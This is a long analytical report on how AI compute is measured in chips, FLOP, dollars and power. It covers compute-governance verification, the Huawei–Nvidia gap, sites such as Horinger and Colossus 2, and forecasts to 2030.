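Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training models across many small clusters, which satellite images and site inspections may miss. They expect staff interviews and whistleblower programs to work better against dispersed training, since it would still involve many people. Shavit accepts that small runs on ordinary computers will escape monitoring, and argues that governments should not try to police personal devices.

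### Telling training from other uses

Most legal thresholds are set in training FLOP, the unit outsiders can observe least. A data center that trains models may use the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Outsiders who know a site's capacity can calculate the most FLOP it could have performed in a month, but not how many it used to train a particular model.

Power readings could help show what chips are being used for, because training and inference often produce different patterns of demand. Baker and colleagues think sensors could distinguish the two in broad terms. But the readings would not show which model a developer had trained or whether the developer had followed the rules. To check this, they propose that developers declare each large job. Inspectors would rerun random parts of it and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the chips' time and power.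 Rules that only cap how many chips an organization owns would need none of these steps, because inspectors would not have to know what the chips were doing.

### When power and chip records disagree

Suppose a company declares 50,000 H100s at one site, and the manufacturer's sales records agree. With their servers and switches, these chips need about 73 megawatts of IT power. An analyst counts the cooling equipment in a satellite image and estimates 125 megawatts. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, estimation error alone would produce an estimate this high about 2 percent of the time.

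The mismatch has several possible explanations, and different evidence would confirm each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The company installed spare cooling for a later expansion | meters show about 73 megawatts with every chip busy |
| The site has about 36,000 undeclared H100s | meters show about 125 megawatts, and inspectors find extra chips |
| The chips are GB300s, which need more power | serial numbers do not match the declaration |
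| The analyst misidentified the cooling equipment | the equipment's specifications show a lower capacity |

Neither record would have looked suspicious on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases. This caution is sensible because even if every company in Epoch AI's database were honest, about two of the 99 sites would show a mismatch this large by chance.

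Combining methods also makes it harder to hide a site. If three methods each miss a hidden site half the time, and they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But estimates often share a source. At most sites, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from the power, so neither figure can confirm the other. A better check would compare the manufacturer's delivery records with meter readings and, where the operator generates its own electricity, with its gas purchases.

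## How large is the gap between the United States and China in each unit?

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 report that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that those chips will have only about 4 percent of the peak compute of Nvidia's.

Nvidia and Huawei are only rough stand-ins for the United States and China. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. The United States also has other suppliers. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone had more than twice the peak compute of all the chips Huawei will make that year.

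### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, equal to 880,000 and 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a 26-fold gap. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share still reaches only 6 percent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, write that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each one-seventh as fast, which gives it roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's compute.

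The one-seventh figure compares chips at 4-bit precision. Huawei's main chip this year, the Ascend 950, reaches 2,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 trillion. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 4.5 times as fast. Nvidia's total is still about 25 times Huawei's because Nvidia is also selling Rubin chips, which raise its average to 3.9 H100e per chip, compared with 0.59 for Huawei.

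Epoch AI built its Huawei estimate from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 (speculative) | smuggled HBM | 4 TB/s |

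Multiplying the number of Chinese chips by the bandwidth of each gives about 3.9 million terabytes per second, the same as 1.2 million H100s. Nvidia's 2026 chips have the bandwidth of roughly 20 million H100s, so the gap is about 18-fold. Epoch AI reports a 71-fold gap because it counts only the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Nvidia's lead in peak compute is nearly 200-fold.

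### The forecast of a four-year lag

Epoch AI estimates how far Huawei lags Nvidia by finding when Nvidia first sold a chip as fast as Huawei's newest one. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024. Both comparisons put Huawei about four years behind.

The main reason is transistor density. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent. Huawei therefore has to put more silicon into each package, which raises the risk of defects. It also plans to stack layers of logic on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia expects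 to ship stacked chips in 2028.

Huawei's total output also depends on memory. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

Gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 the gap is 73 × 2.7, or about 200 times. Epoch AI expects it to be 11 × 9, or about 100 times, by 2028. The first factor falls because Chinese memory makers will have expanded, and the second rises because Nvidia will have moved to chips that do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte of memory.

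Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, still less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

The forecast is less certain for individual chips. Somala and Bye report that Huawei sped up its roadmap in September and is aiming for a sevenfold gain over two generations. A sevenfold gain over the 950 would give Huawei a chip that runs at about 14,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, roughly the speed of the B300, which Nvidia was already selling in 2025. If Huawei managed this by late 2028, it would be about three years behind instead of four.

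### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China by AI capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too little cooling for modern AI servers. In the other two, they found four buildings whose cooling equipment could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

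Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Satellite images showed water vapour above a cooling tower at one building and the coloured blurs left by moving fan blades at others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) scales the capacity down to match a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent in the area, which gives 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The table compares the result with Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2.

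| Measure | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
| Peak compute | 81,000 H100e | 1.11 million H100e | 7% |

The 90 percent interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI has also estimated Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5 percent.

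The cost row adds almost no information. Both sites come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, so Epoch AI has probably applied the same cost per watt to each. If Chinese construction is cheaper or Huawei supplies itself with chips at cost, Horinger's true cost is lower than the estimate.

The conversion to H100e favors Huawei. The 910C has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, at 0.76 H100e. In an 8-bit comparison, it would count for about half as much, and Horinger would have about 4 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

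The lag is shorter when measured by how long ago the world's largest data center was the size of Horinger. According to Epoch AI, the largest had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size. But the size of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since then. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Colossus 2 should already have more than 1.8 million.

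### Z.ai's gigawatt

In July 2026 the Chinese AI developer Z.ai finished building a "1GW-class" data center that uses only Chinese chips, according to TechNode (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Part of it was already running. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* called the site one of the clearest signs that Beijing's effort to build around US export controls is working.

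A gigawatt is more than five times Horinger's operating IT power and slightly more than Colossus 2's. The reported gigawatt is good evidence that a Chinese company can obtain the land, buildings and electricity for one of the largest sites. It does not show how many chips Z.ai has installed, and the reports do not say whether it is IT power or facility power.

If the whole gigawatt were IT power and Z.ai used the same mix of chips as Horinger, the site would need about 660,000 chips, more than 40 percent of Huawei's output for 2026. It would have about 480,000 H100e, less than half as much as Colossus 2. If it used the newer 950DT instead, at the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, it would have about 270,000 H100e. TechNode also reports that Z.ai runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would need only about 75 megawatts.

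### Measured inference

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's 950DT chip, along with figures from live traffic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, 97.2 percent of them already cached. Each chip could read about 26,000 new tokens per second at full load.

大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, gives 78,000 for the Nvidia chip in the same comparison, three times the Huawei chip's figure. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the Huawei chip earned 118 yuan an hour and the Nvidia chip 318 yuan, a 2.7-fold gap. The data cover two hours, one model and one type of machine, and the revenue figures assume an 80 percent load. DeepSeek did not name the Nvidia chip, but 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from the published code that it is a B200 or GB200.

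These gaps are about half as large as the gap in peak speed. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* lists peak 8-bit speeds of 804 trillion FLOP/s for the 950DT and 4,500 trillion for the B200, which makes the B200 5.6 times as fast. The article's text-generation speeds are estimates read from DeepSeek's charts, so the figures below are approximate.

| Requests per chip at once | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT's share |
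|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the B200 has only twice as much as the 950DT, so much of the B200's extra arithmetic speed goes unused. The two chips perform almost equally at eight requests per chip, but that result has little commercial value because few customers would share the cost of each chip. From the speed DeepSeek's users get, 钛媒体 infers that the live service runs at about 64 requests per chip, where the 950DT does nearly half as much work as the B200.

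Nvidia's chip also falls further short of its peak arithmetic speed. 赵 reports that when processing prompts with DeepSeek's attention software, the B200 performs 1,350 trillion operations per second, about 30 percent of its peak. The Ascend 950 performs 425 trillion, about 53 percent of the 950DT's peak.

The results do not carry over to training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and returned to Nvidia. The South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. 赵 cites several sources who expect DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's next generation of chips, which would be a much harder test.

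### The gap in each unit

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. That is about $8,000 for each of its 1.5 million chips, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, perhaps because the 950PR is much cheaper. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would cost about $236 billion at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300.

| Unit | China | United States | Gap | Range | Source and date |
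|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales in 2026 | Huawei, $12 billion | Nvidia, about $236 billion | 20× | 8× if Huawei's chips averaged $20,000 | Tom's Hardware, 2026; Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| IT power of a leading site | Horinger, 170 MW | Colossus 2, 946 MW | 5.6× | 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 | Epoch AI, November 2026; Epoch AI, August 2026 |
| Chips made in 2026 | Huawei, 1.5 million | Nvidia, 5.9 million | 3.9× | median estimates | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
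| Peak compute made in 2026 | Huawei, 0.88 million H100e | Nvidia, 23 million H100e | 26× | at least 16× | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Memory bandwidth made in 2026 | Huawei, equal to 1.2 million H100s | Nvidia, equal to about 20 million H100s | 18× | 71× with Chinese HBM only | calculated from Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Measured inference per chip | 950DT, 26,000 new tokens read per second | probably a B200, 78,000 | 3× | 1.1× to 2.8× when generating text | 大G看科技 and 钛媒体, December 2026 |

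The last row compares single chips, so the gap in total output also depends on the number of chips. If every Huawei chip were a 950DT and every Nvidia chip a B200, Nvidia's inference output would be about 11 times Huawei's (a 2.7-fold gap per chip multiplied by a 3.9-fold gap in units). The true gap is probably larger, because half of Huawei's chips have much slower memory than the 950DT and Nvidia is also shipping Rubin chips.

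### Evidence that the controls work

Peak compute and the Horinger comparison give the best support for the controls, because memory and advanced manufacturing, both restricted by the United States, hold Huawei back. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, which is another sign of shortages.

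Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's, so a hundredfold increase would put Huawei well ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which is plausible if it counts only chips made entirely with Chinese HBM. The council also estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits the data better, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028.

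Comparing production leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese developers already use. It also can't separate the effect of the export controls from Nvidia's earlier lead, since nobody knows how much Huawei would be making without the controls.

### Evidence that China is catching up

Counting chips most supports the view that China is catching up. Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025 and Nvidia sold 4.5 million, a 5.6-fold lead that has shrunk to 3.9-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew about 24 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips.

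But much of Huawei's growth comes from chips with slower memory and from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Market share is also misleading. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would win about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, but Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. Chinese suppliers could therefore gain share without improving their chips.

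Connecting more chips can make up for slow ones, but this uses more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips and has almost twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, according to SemiAnalysis. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* puts its power use at 3.9 times the rack's, so it does about half as much arithmetic per watt.

China can tolerate that because it has invested heavily in power generation and transmission, which makes new data centers easier to supply (Fortune, 2026). This mainly speeds up construction. In Epoch AI's cost model, electricity accounts for only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site, so even free power would save little. Abundant power also cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

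State money matters more for demand. WireByte's *China Proposes $295 Billion AI Data Center Grid Focused on Domestic Chips* (2026) describes a reported five-year plan under which at least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. The plan averages $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were on track to spend in 2026, though its total leaves out what Chinese companies spend themselves. The 80 percent rule would guarantee Huawei buyers even where Nvidia's chips are the better value. At DeepSeek's revenue figures, Huawei's 950DT is the better purchase only if it costs less than 37 percent as much to own and run as its Nvidia rival. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT's price is half that of a B300.

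Analysts also disagree about Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call it "already mature and well developed". DeepSeek's results support Shan and Patel's view for inference, and the failed R2 run supports Epoch AI's for training, though the run predates the latest software. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts as a burden alongside the shortage of FLOP. DeepSeek's published code should reduce this work for other Chinese companies that use the same chips.

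## How does the choice of unit change forecasts and policy priorities?

A forecast of AI compute usually starts from one unit, such as yearly spending, and converts it into the others. Forecasters who start from different units can reach very different totals for 2030, and each starting point draws attention to a different shortage.

### One dataset in several units

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measures the same machines in every unit. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to March 2025 and fits growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

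| Quantity | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance at 16 bits | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Facility power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.25 to 1.43 |

The rates roughly fit the identities from the first section. Multiplying growth in chips by growth in performance per chip gives 2.56-fold growth, and multiplying growth in power by growth in performance per watt gives 2.68-fold. Dividing performance growth by cost growth gives a 1.32-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar. This is slower than the 1.49-fold gain in Epoch AI's chip sales study, which covers later years and counts all formats.

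The difference between 2.5-fold and 2.68-fold annual growth is well within the intervals, but it compounds. From March 2025 to June 2030, the first rate multiplies performance by about 123 and the second by about 177.

The identity for training compute also holds. Measured in each chip's fastest format, the performance of companies' largest systems grew 3.0-fold a year, while the length of the largest training runs grew 1.4-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, the rate an earlier study found for the largest training runs. Run length can't keep rising at that pace, because the largest runs would last about 16 months by 2030. If it levels off, hardware performance will have to grow faster to keep training compute on trend.

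### One cluster in 2030

The study projects these trends forward from xAI's Colossus, the largest known system in March 2025.

| Unit | Colossus, March 2025 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e at 16 bits | 200,000 | 3 million | 20 million |
| Chips | 200,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Facility power | 300 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |

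Two million chips is plausible, since that is about a third of what Nvidia should make in 2026 alone. The cost is very high but not out of reach. Including about $90 billion for the buildings, the cluster would cost roughly two fifths of what the largest cloud companies were on track to spend in 2026.

The power figure is the first to look implausible. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and almost half of the 19.6 gigawatts of combined facility capacity at the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks. The study's researchers consider 2 gigawatts feasible in 2028, but they expect a 9-gigawatt site to face severe problems with permits and equipment supply.

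The 9-gigawatt figure is also sensitive to rounding in the growth rate. Colossus would grow from 300 megawatts to about 11 gigawatts if its power exactly doubled every year, while growth of 1.9 times a year gives the study's figure. The cost and power projections agree with each other, since they imply about $32 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings, close to the $29 billion that Epoch AI (2025) gave as typical for AI data centers.

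### What companies had built by late 2026

Colossus 2 was the largest data center by compute in June 2026, so it can be set against the study's projection for that month.

| Unit | Projection for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 500,000 | 1.11 million | 2.2 |
| Chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 1.5 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion | 1.7 |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1.1 to 1.3 GW | 1.9 to 2.2 |

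Two of the Colossus 2 figures are converted from other figures. The hardware cost is about two thirds of Epoch AI's $35.8 billion estimate for the whole site, and the total power is the site's 946 megawatts of IT power multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The study also rounded its projections down. Without rounding, its trend gives about 630,000 H100e for June 2026 and doesn't reach 1.11 million until early 2027, about seven months after Colossus 2 did.

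Since the study's data ended, the record for compute at one site has begun doubling every seven months instead of nine, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued from Colossus 2, the largest site in June 2030 would have about 130 million H100e, more than six times the study's projection. The record for IT power, doubling every ten months, would reach about 26 gigawatts. That is nearly as much as all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025, so power would become a problem sooner than on the study's trend.

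Which data center counts as the largest also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first in November 2026, but the site is third by compute.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
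| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle's Trainium chips probably explain why it has a third less peak compute per megawatt than the others.

Records for single sites may matter less in future. The study forecasts that power shortages will push companies toward training one model across several locations, and notes reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained this way. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each combining several campuses. If a developer can train across sites, the total compute it controls is a better forecast target than its largest building. A legal threshold for a single data center, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would also miss more of the largest training runs.

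### Forecasts that start from money

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI could change the world economy. It assumes that one planner decides how much to spend on chips, factories, data centers and research each year, so as to give people the most consumption over time. The first part of the model turns that spending into effective compute:

Effective FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

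The second part estimates how many work tasks AI can do with that compute, and the third calculates economic output. Some of that output pays for more AI, so growth in the model can accelerate. Research spending improves algorithms and FLOP per dollar.

Users can set a ceiling on hardware efficiency, and the choice matters a great deal in the long run. If the ceiling is 100 times today's FLOP per dollar, hardware improving at 49 percent a year would reach it in just under 12 years. After that, compute could grow only as fast as spending, apart from gains in algorithms. Epoch AI's interval for price-performance growth, 36 to 66 percent a year, gives a range of 9 to 15 years for reaching the ceiling.

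A spending model can hide physical shortages. *GATE* makes it more expensive to expand compute and other capital quickly, and it includes limits on energy. A shortage of transformers would therefore mostly appear as a higher cost, even though a company might have to wait years for one at any price. *GATE* also leaves out the supply of training data and treats algorithmic progress as a single number. An optional setting models investors as unsure how much compute automation needs, which would normally make them invest more slowly.

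EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects data center spending to rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. If price-performance keeps improving 49 percent a year, yearly purchases of compute would grow about 4.7-fold over those two years. If it improves 36 percent a year, they would grow 3.9-fold, and at 66 percent, 5.8-fold.

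### Forecasts that start from power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the best-known forecast in watt-hours. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which follows the policies governments have already adopted or announced.

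The projection covers every kind of data center. For AI-focused sites alone, the IEA expects electricity use to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year. Use at those sites rose 50 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 7.6, so the forecast depends on growth slowing sharply.

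The IEA expects a slowdown because of limits on supply. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the central outlook to 2030 close to the 2025 one, despite much higher investment, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that these bottlenecks make faster growth less likely in the near term. But companies are investing to remove them, which could push demand higher after 2030. The near-term figure is therefore mostly a judgment about how fast suppliers can build.

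A thousand terawatt-hours over a year is an average draw of 114 gigawatts, and the increase of about 500 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 57 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that the average draw of AI data centers is typically 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the increase would need about 71 to 95 gigawatts of new capacity.

In its outlook, the IEA expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centers by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, with AI sites taking about three quarters of the added investment, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026). Dividing $4 trillion by 71 to 95 gigawatts gives $42 billion to $56 billion per gigawatt, which fits Jensen Huang's figure of about $50 billion. Under Bank of America's forecast, spending would reach the same $4 trillion by the end of 2028, two years sooner. The two totals may not cover the same things, but the bank's forecast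 seems to leave much less room for construction delays.

### Forecasts that start from chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates chip output in 2030 from production in 2024 and annual growth. Production in 2024 was between 2 million and 4.5 million chips, and an earlier study had estimated that it could grow 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year. The result is 7.4 million to 144 million chips, a range too wide for most planning. The low end already looks too low, because Nvidia and Huawei alone should make about 7.4 million chips in 2026.

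The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a narrower compute forecast in 2025. It multiplied 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production by a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip performance to get about 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute. At that rate, the total rises from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million at the end of 2027.

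The forecast has held up well so far. Its growth rate implies about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 34 million in September 2026, compared with estimates of about 20 million and 40 million in the section on chip counts. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100 million around September 2027, a few months earlier than forecast.

### How a wrong efficiency trend changes the result

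Analysts need a rate of improvement in FLOP/s per watt to compare power forecasts with chip forecasts. The table applies four rates to the five years from the end of 2025, when the world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts. The middle column starts from the IEA's forecast that electricity use at AI sites will triple, and the last column starts from compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in FLOP/s per watt | Compute in 2030 if AI's electricity use triples | Power needed in 2030 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
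|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 10 times as much | 920 GW |
| 1.34-fold | 13 times as much | 680 GW |
| 1.40-fold | 16 times as much | 540 GW |
| 2.0-fold | 96 times as much | 92 GW |

The first three rates come from Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips, the supercomputer study, and Epoch AI's 2024 study of leading chips. Using 1.40 instead of 1.26 changes either forecast by a factor of about 1.7 over five years.

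The two kinds of forecast agree only if efficiency doubles every year, which none of the studies found. If efficiency improves 1.40-fold a year, the chip trend would need 540 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI puts 30 gigawatts at roughly 5 percent of the average load on the US grid, so 540 gigawatts would be about 90 percent of that load. Chip sales will almost certainly have to grow more slowly before then. The tripling forecast by the IEA, however, would limit growth in compute to about 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent rate.

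An accurate electricity forecast can still badly underestimate how much text or code AI systems will produce, because tokens per joule have risen faster than peak FLOP/s per watt.

### If power is scarce

A government that thinks power is the main limit will prioritize transmission lines, permits, turbines and transformers. The supercomputer study concludes that power is likely to become the main constraint on growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) goes further, claiming that power grids, not AI chips, are already the real bottleneck. The IEA calls for urgent investment in grids. It counts fewer than 100 large AI projects that would together need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, finishing every planned project would take more power than the region's current peak demand.

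Measuring compute in watts also draws attention to emissions, which a chip count leaves out. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60 percent of the electricity for US data centers by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centers in China. Data center emissions would rise 70 percent while electricity use doubled, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15 percent.

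The evidence from 2026 supports a weaker version of this view. Power is slow to arrive, but large companies have found ways around the grid. Colossus 2 reached its present size running mostly on its owner's gas turbines. Stargate went from 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April to 0.824 gigawatts of IT power at its Abilene site alone by November. Some developers have gone abroad instead. The fifth-largest AI data center by IT power is DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, one of the countries where the United States began requiring chip licenses in November. Power shortages at home can therefore create export control problems elsewhere.

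### If chips are scarce

A government that sees chips as the limit will care most about fabs, memory plants and export controls. The best evidence that chips are the limit is TSMC's admission in mid-2026 that its packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. The IEA counts both chips and power as constraints, and Modern Power Systems reports that its list of shortages includes gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with delays in grid connections.

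To argue that compute is scarce, Epoch AI estimates that people would want 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second from large models at current prices. Part of the estimate is based on a scenario in which every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple, who may spend up to $300 a day. Other measures of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year. Supply was 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 and has been growing 3.4-fold a year.

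At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold each year. With the highest demand and the lowest supply, the world was already short in 2025, while with the opposite extremes, supply would last until early 2030. Epoch AI also warns that nobody knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. The estimate is much stronger evidence of a shortage for coding agents, which use long prompts, than of a shortage for everyone. Anthropic's lower usage limits at peak hours are consistent with the narrower shortage.

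If about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 are Rubins and the rest are similar to GB300s, they will need about 18 gigawatts of facility power. The IEA projects that data centers of every kind will add about 14 to 19 gigawatts a year. Nvidia's chips alone would use nearly all of that or more, before counting Google's or Amazon's. Either power is being built faster than the IEA expects, some chips are replacing older ones, or many are waiting for a site.

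Most likely, packaging and memory limited the world's total compute in 2026, while power determined where and how soon companies could install it. If chip output keeps growing at its recent pace, power will probably become the tighter limit within a few years.

Whether chips or power is in shorter supply matters for export policy. When chips are scarce, each H200 that Nvidia sells to China might otherwise have gone to an American buyer, or it uses memory and packaging that could have gone into another chip. The supply certification in the H200 rule addresses that problem. If American companies had more chips than they could power, the certification would protect very little, and the case against sales would rest entirely on what China could do with the chips.

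### If money is scarce

The supercomputer study also argues that none of the trends can continue unless AI earns enough to justify the investment. On this view, the most important questions are about capital markets, such as whether a fall in AI companies' share prices would stop construction. The sums are large enough to affect whole economies. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40 percent of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. According to the IEA, five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

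Money did not hold back the largest companies in 2026. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) puts the five companies' capital spending above $400 billion in 2025 and forecasts a 75 percent rise in 2026. Anthropic paid far above the long-term rate for short-term compute, which also suggests that money was easier for it to get than chips and the power to run them. A fall in investment could change this quickly, and chip and power forecasts would give little warning.

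For everyone else, money is already the limit. Companies' share of the compute in the supercomputer dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The largest government system, El Capitan in California, cost about $600 million and had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which cost $7 billion. Universities can rent chips, but they can usually afford only a few thousand at a time.

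Cheaper electricity or more fabs would not close that gap, because the same companies would buy most of the new supply. Governments worried about concentration would do more by paying for researchers' access to compute. The supercomputer study also suggests requiring companies to report their total capacity and the performance of their largest systems. Governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries.
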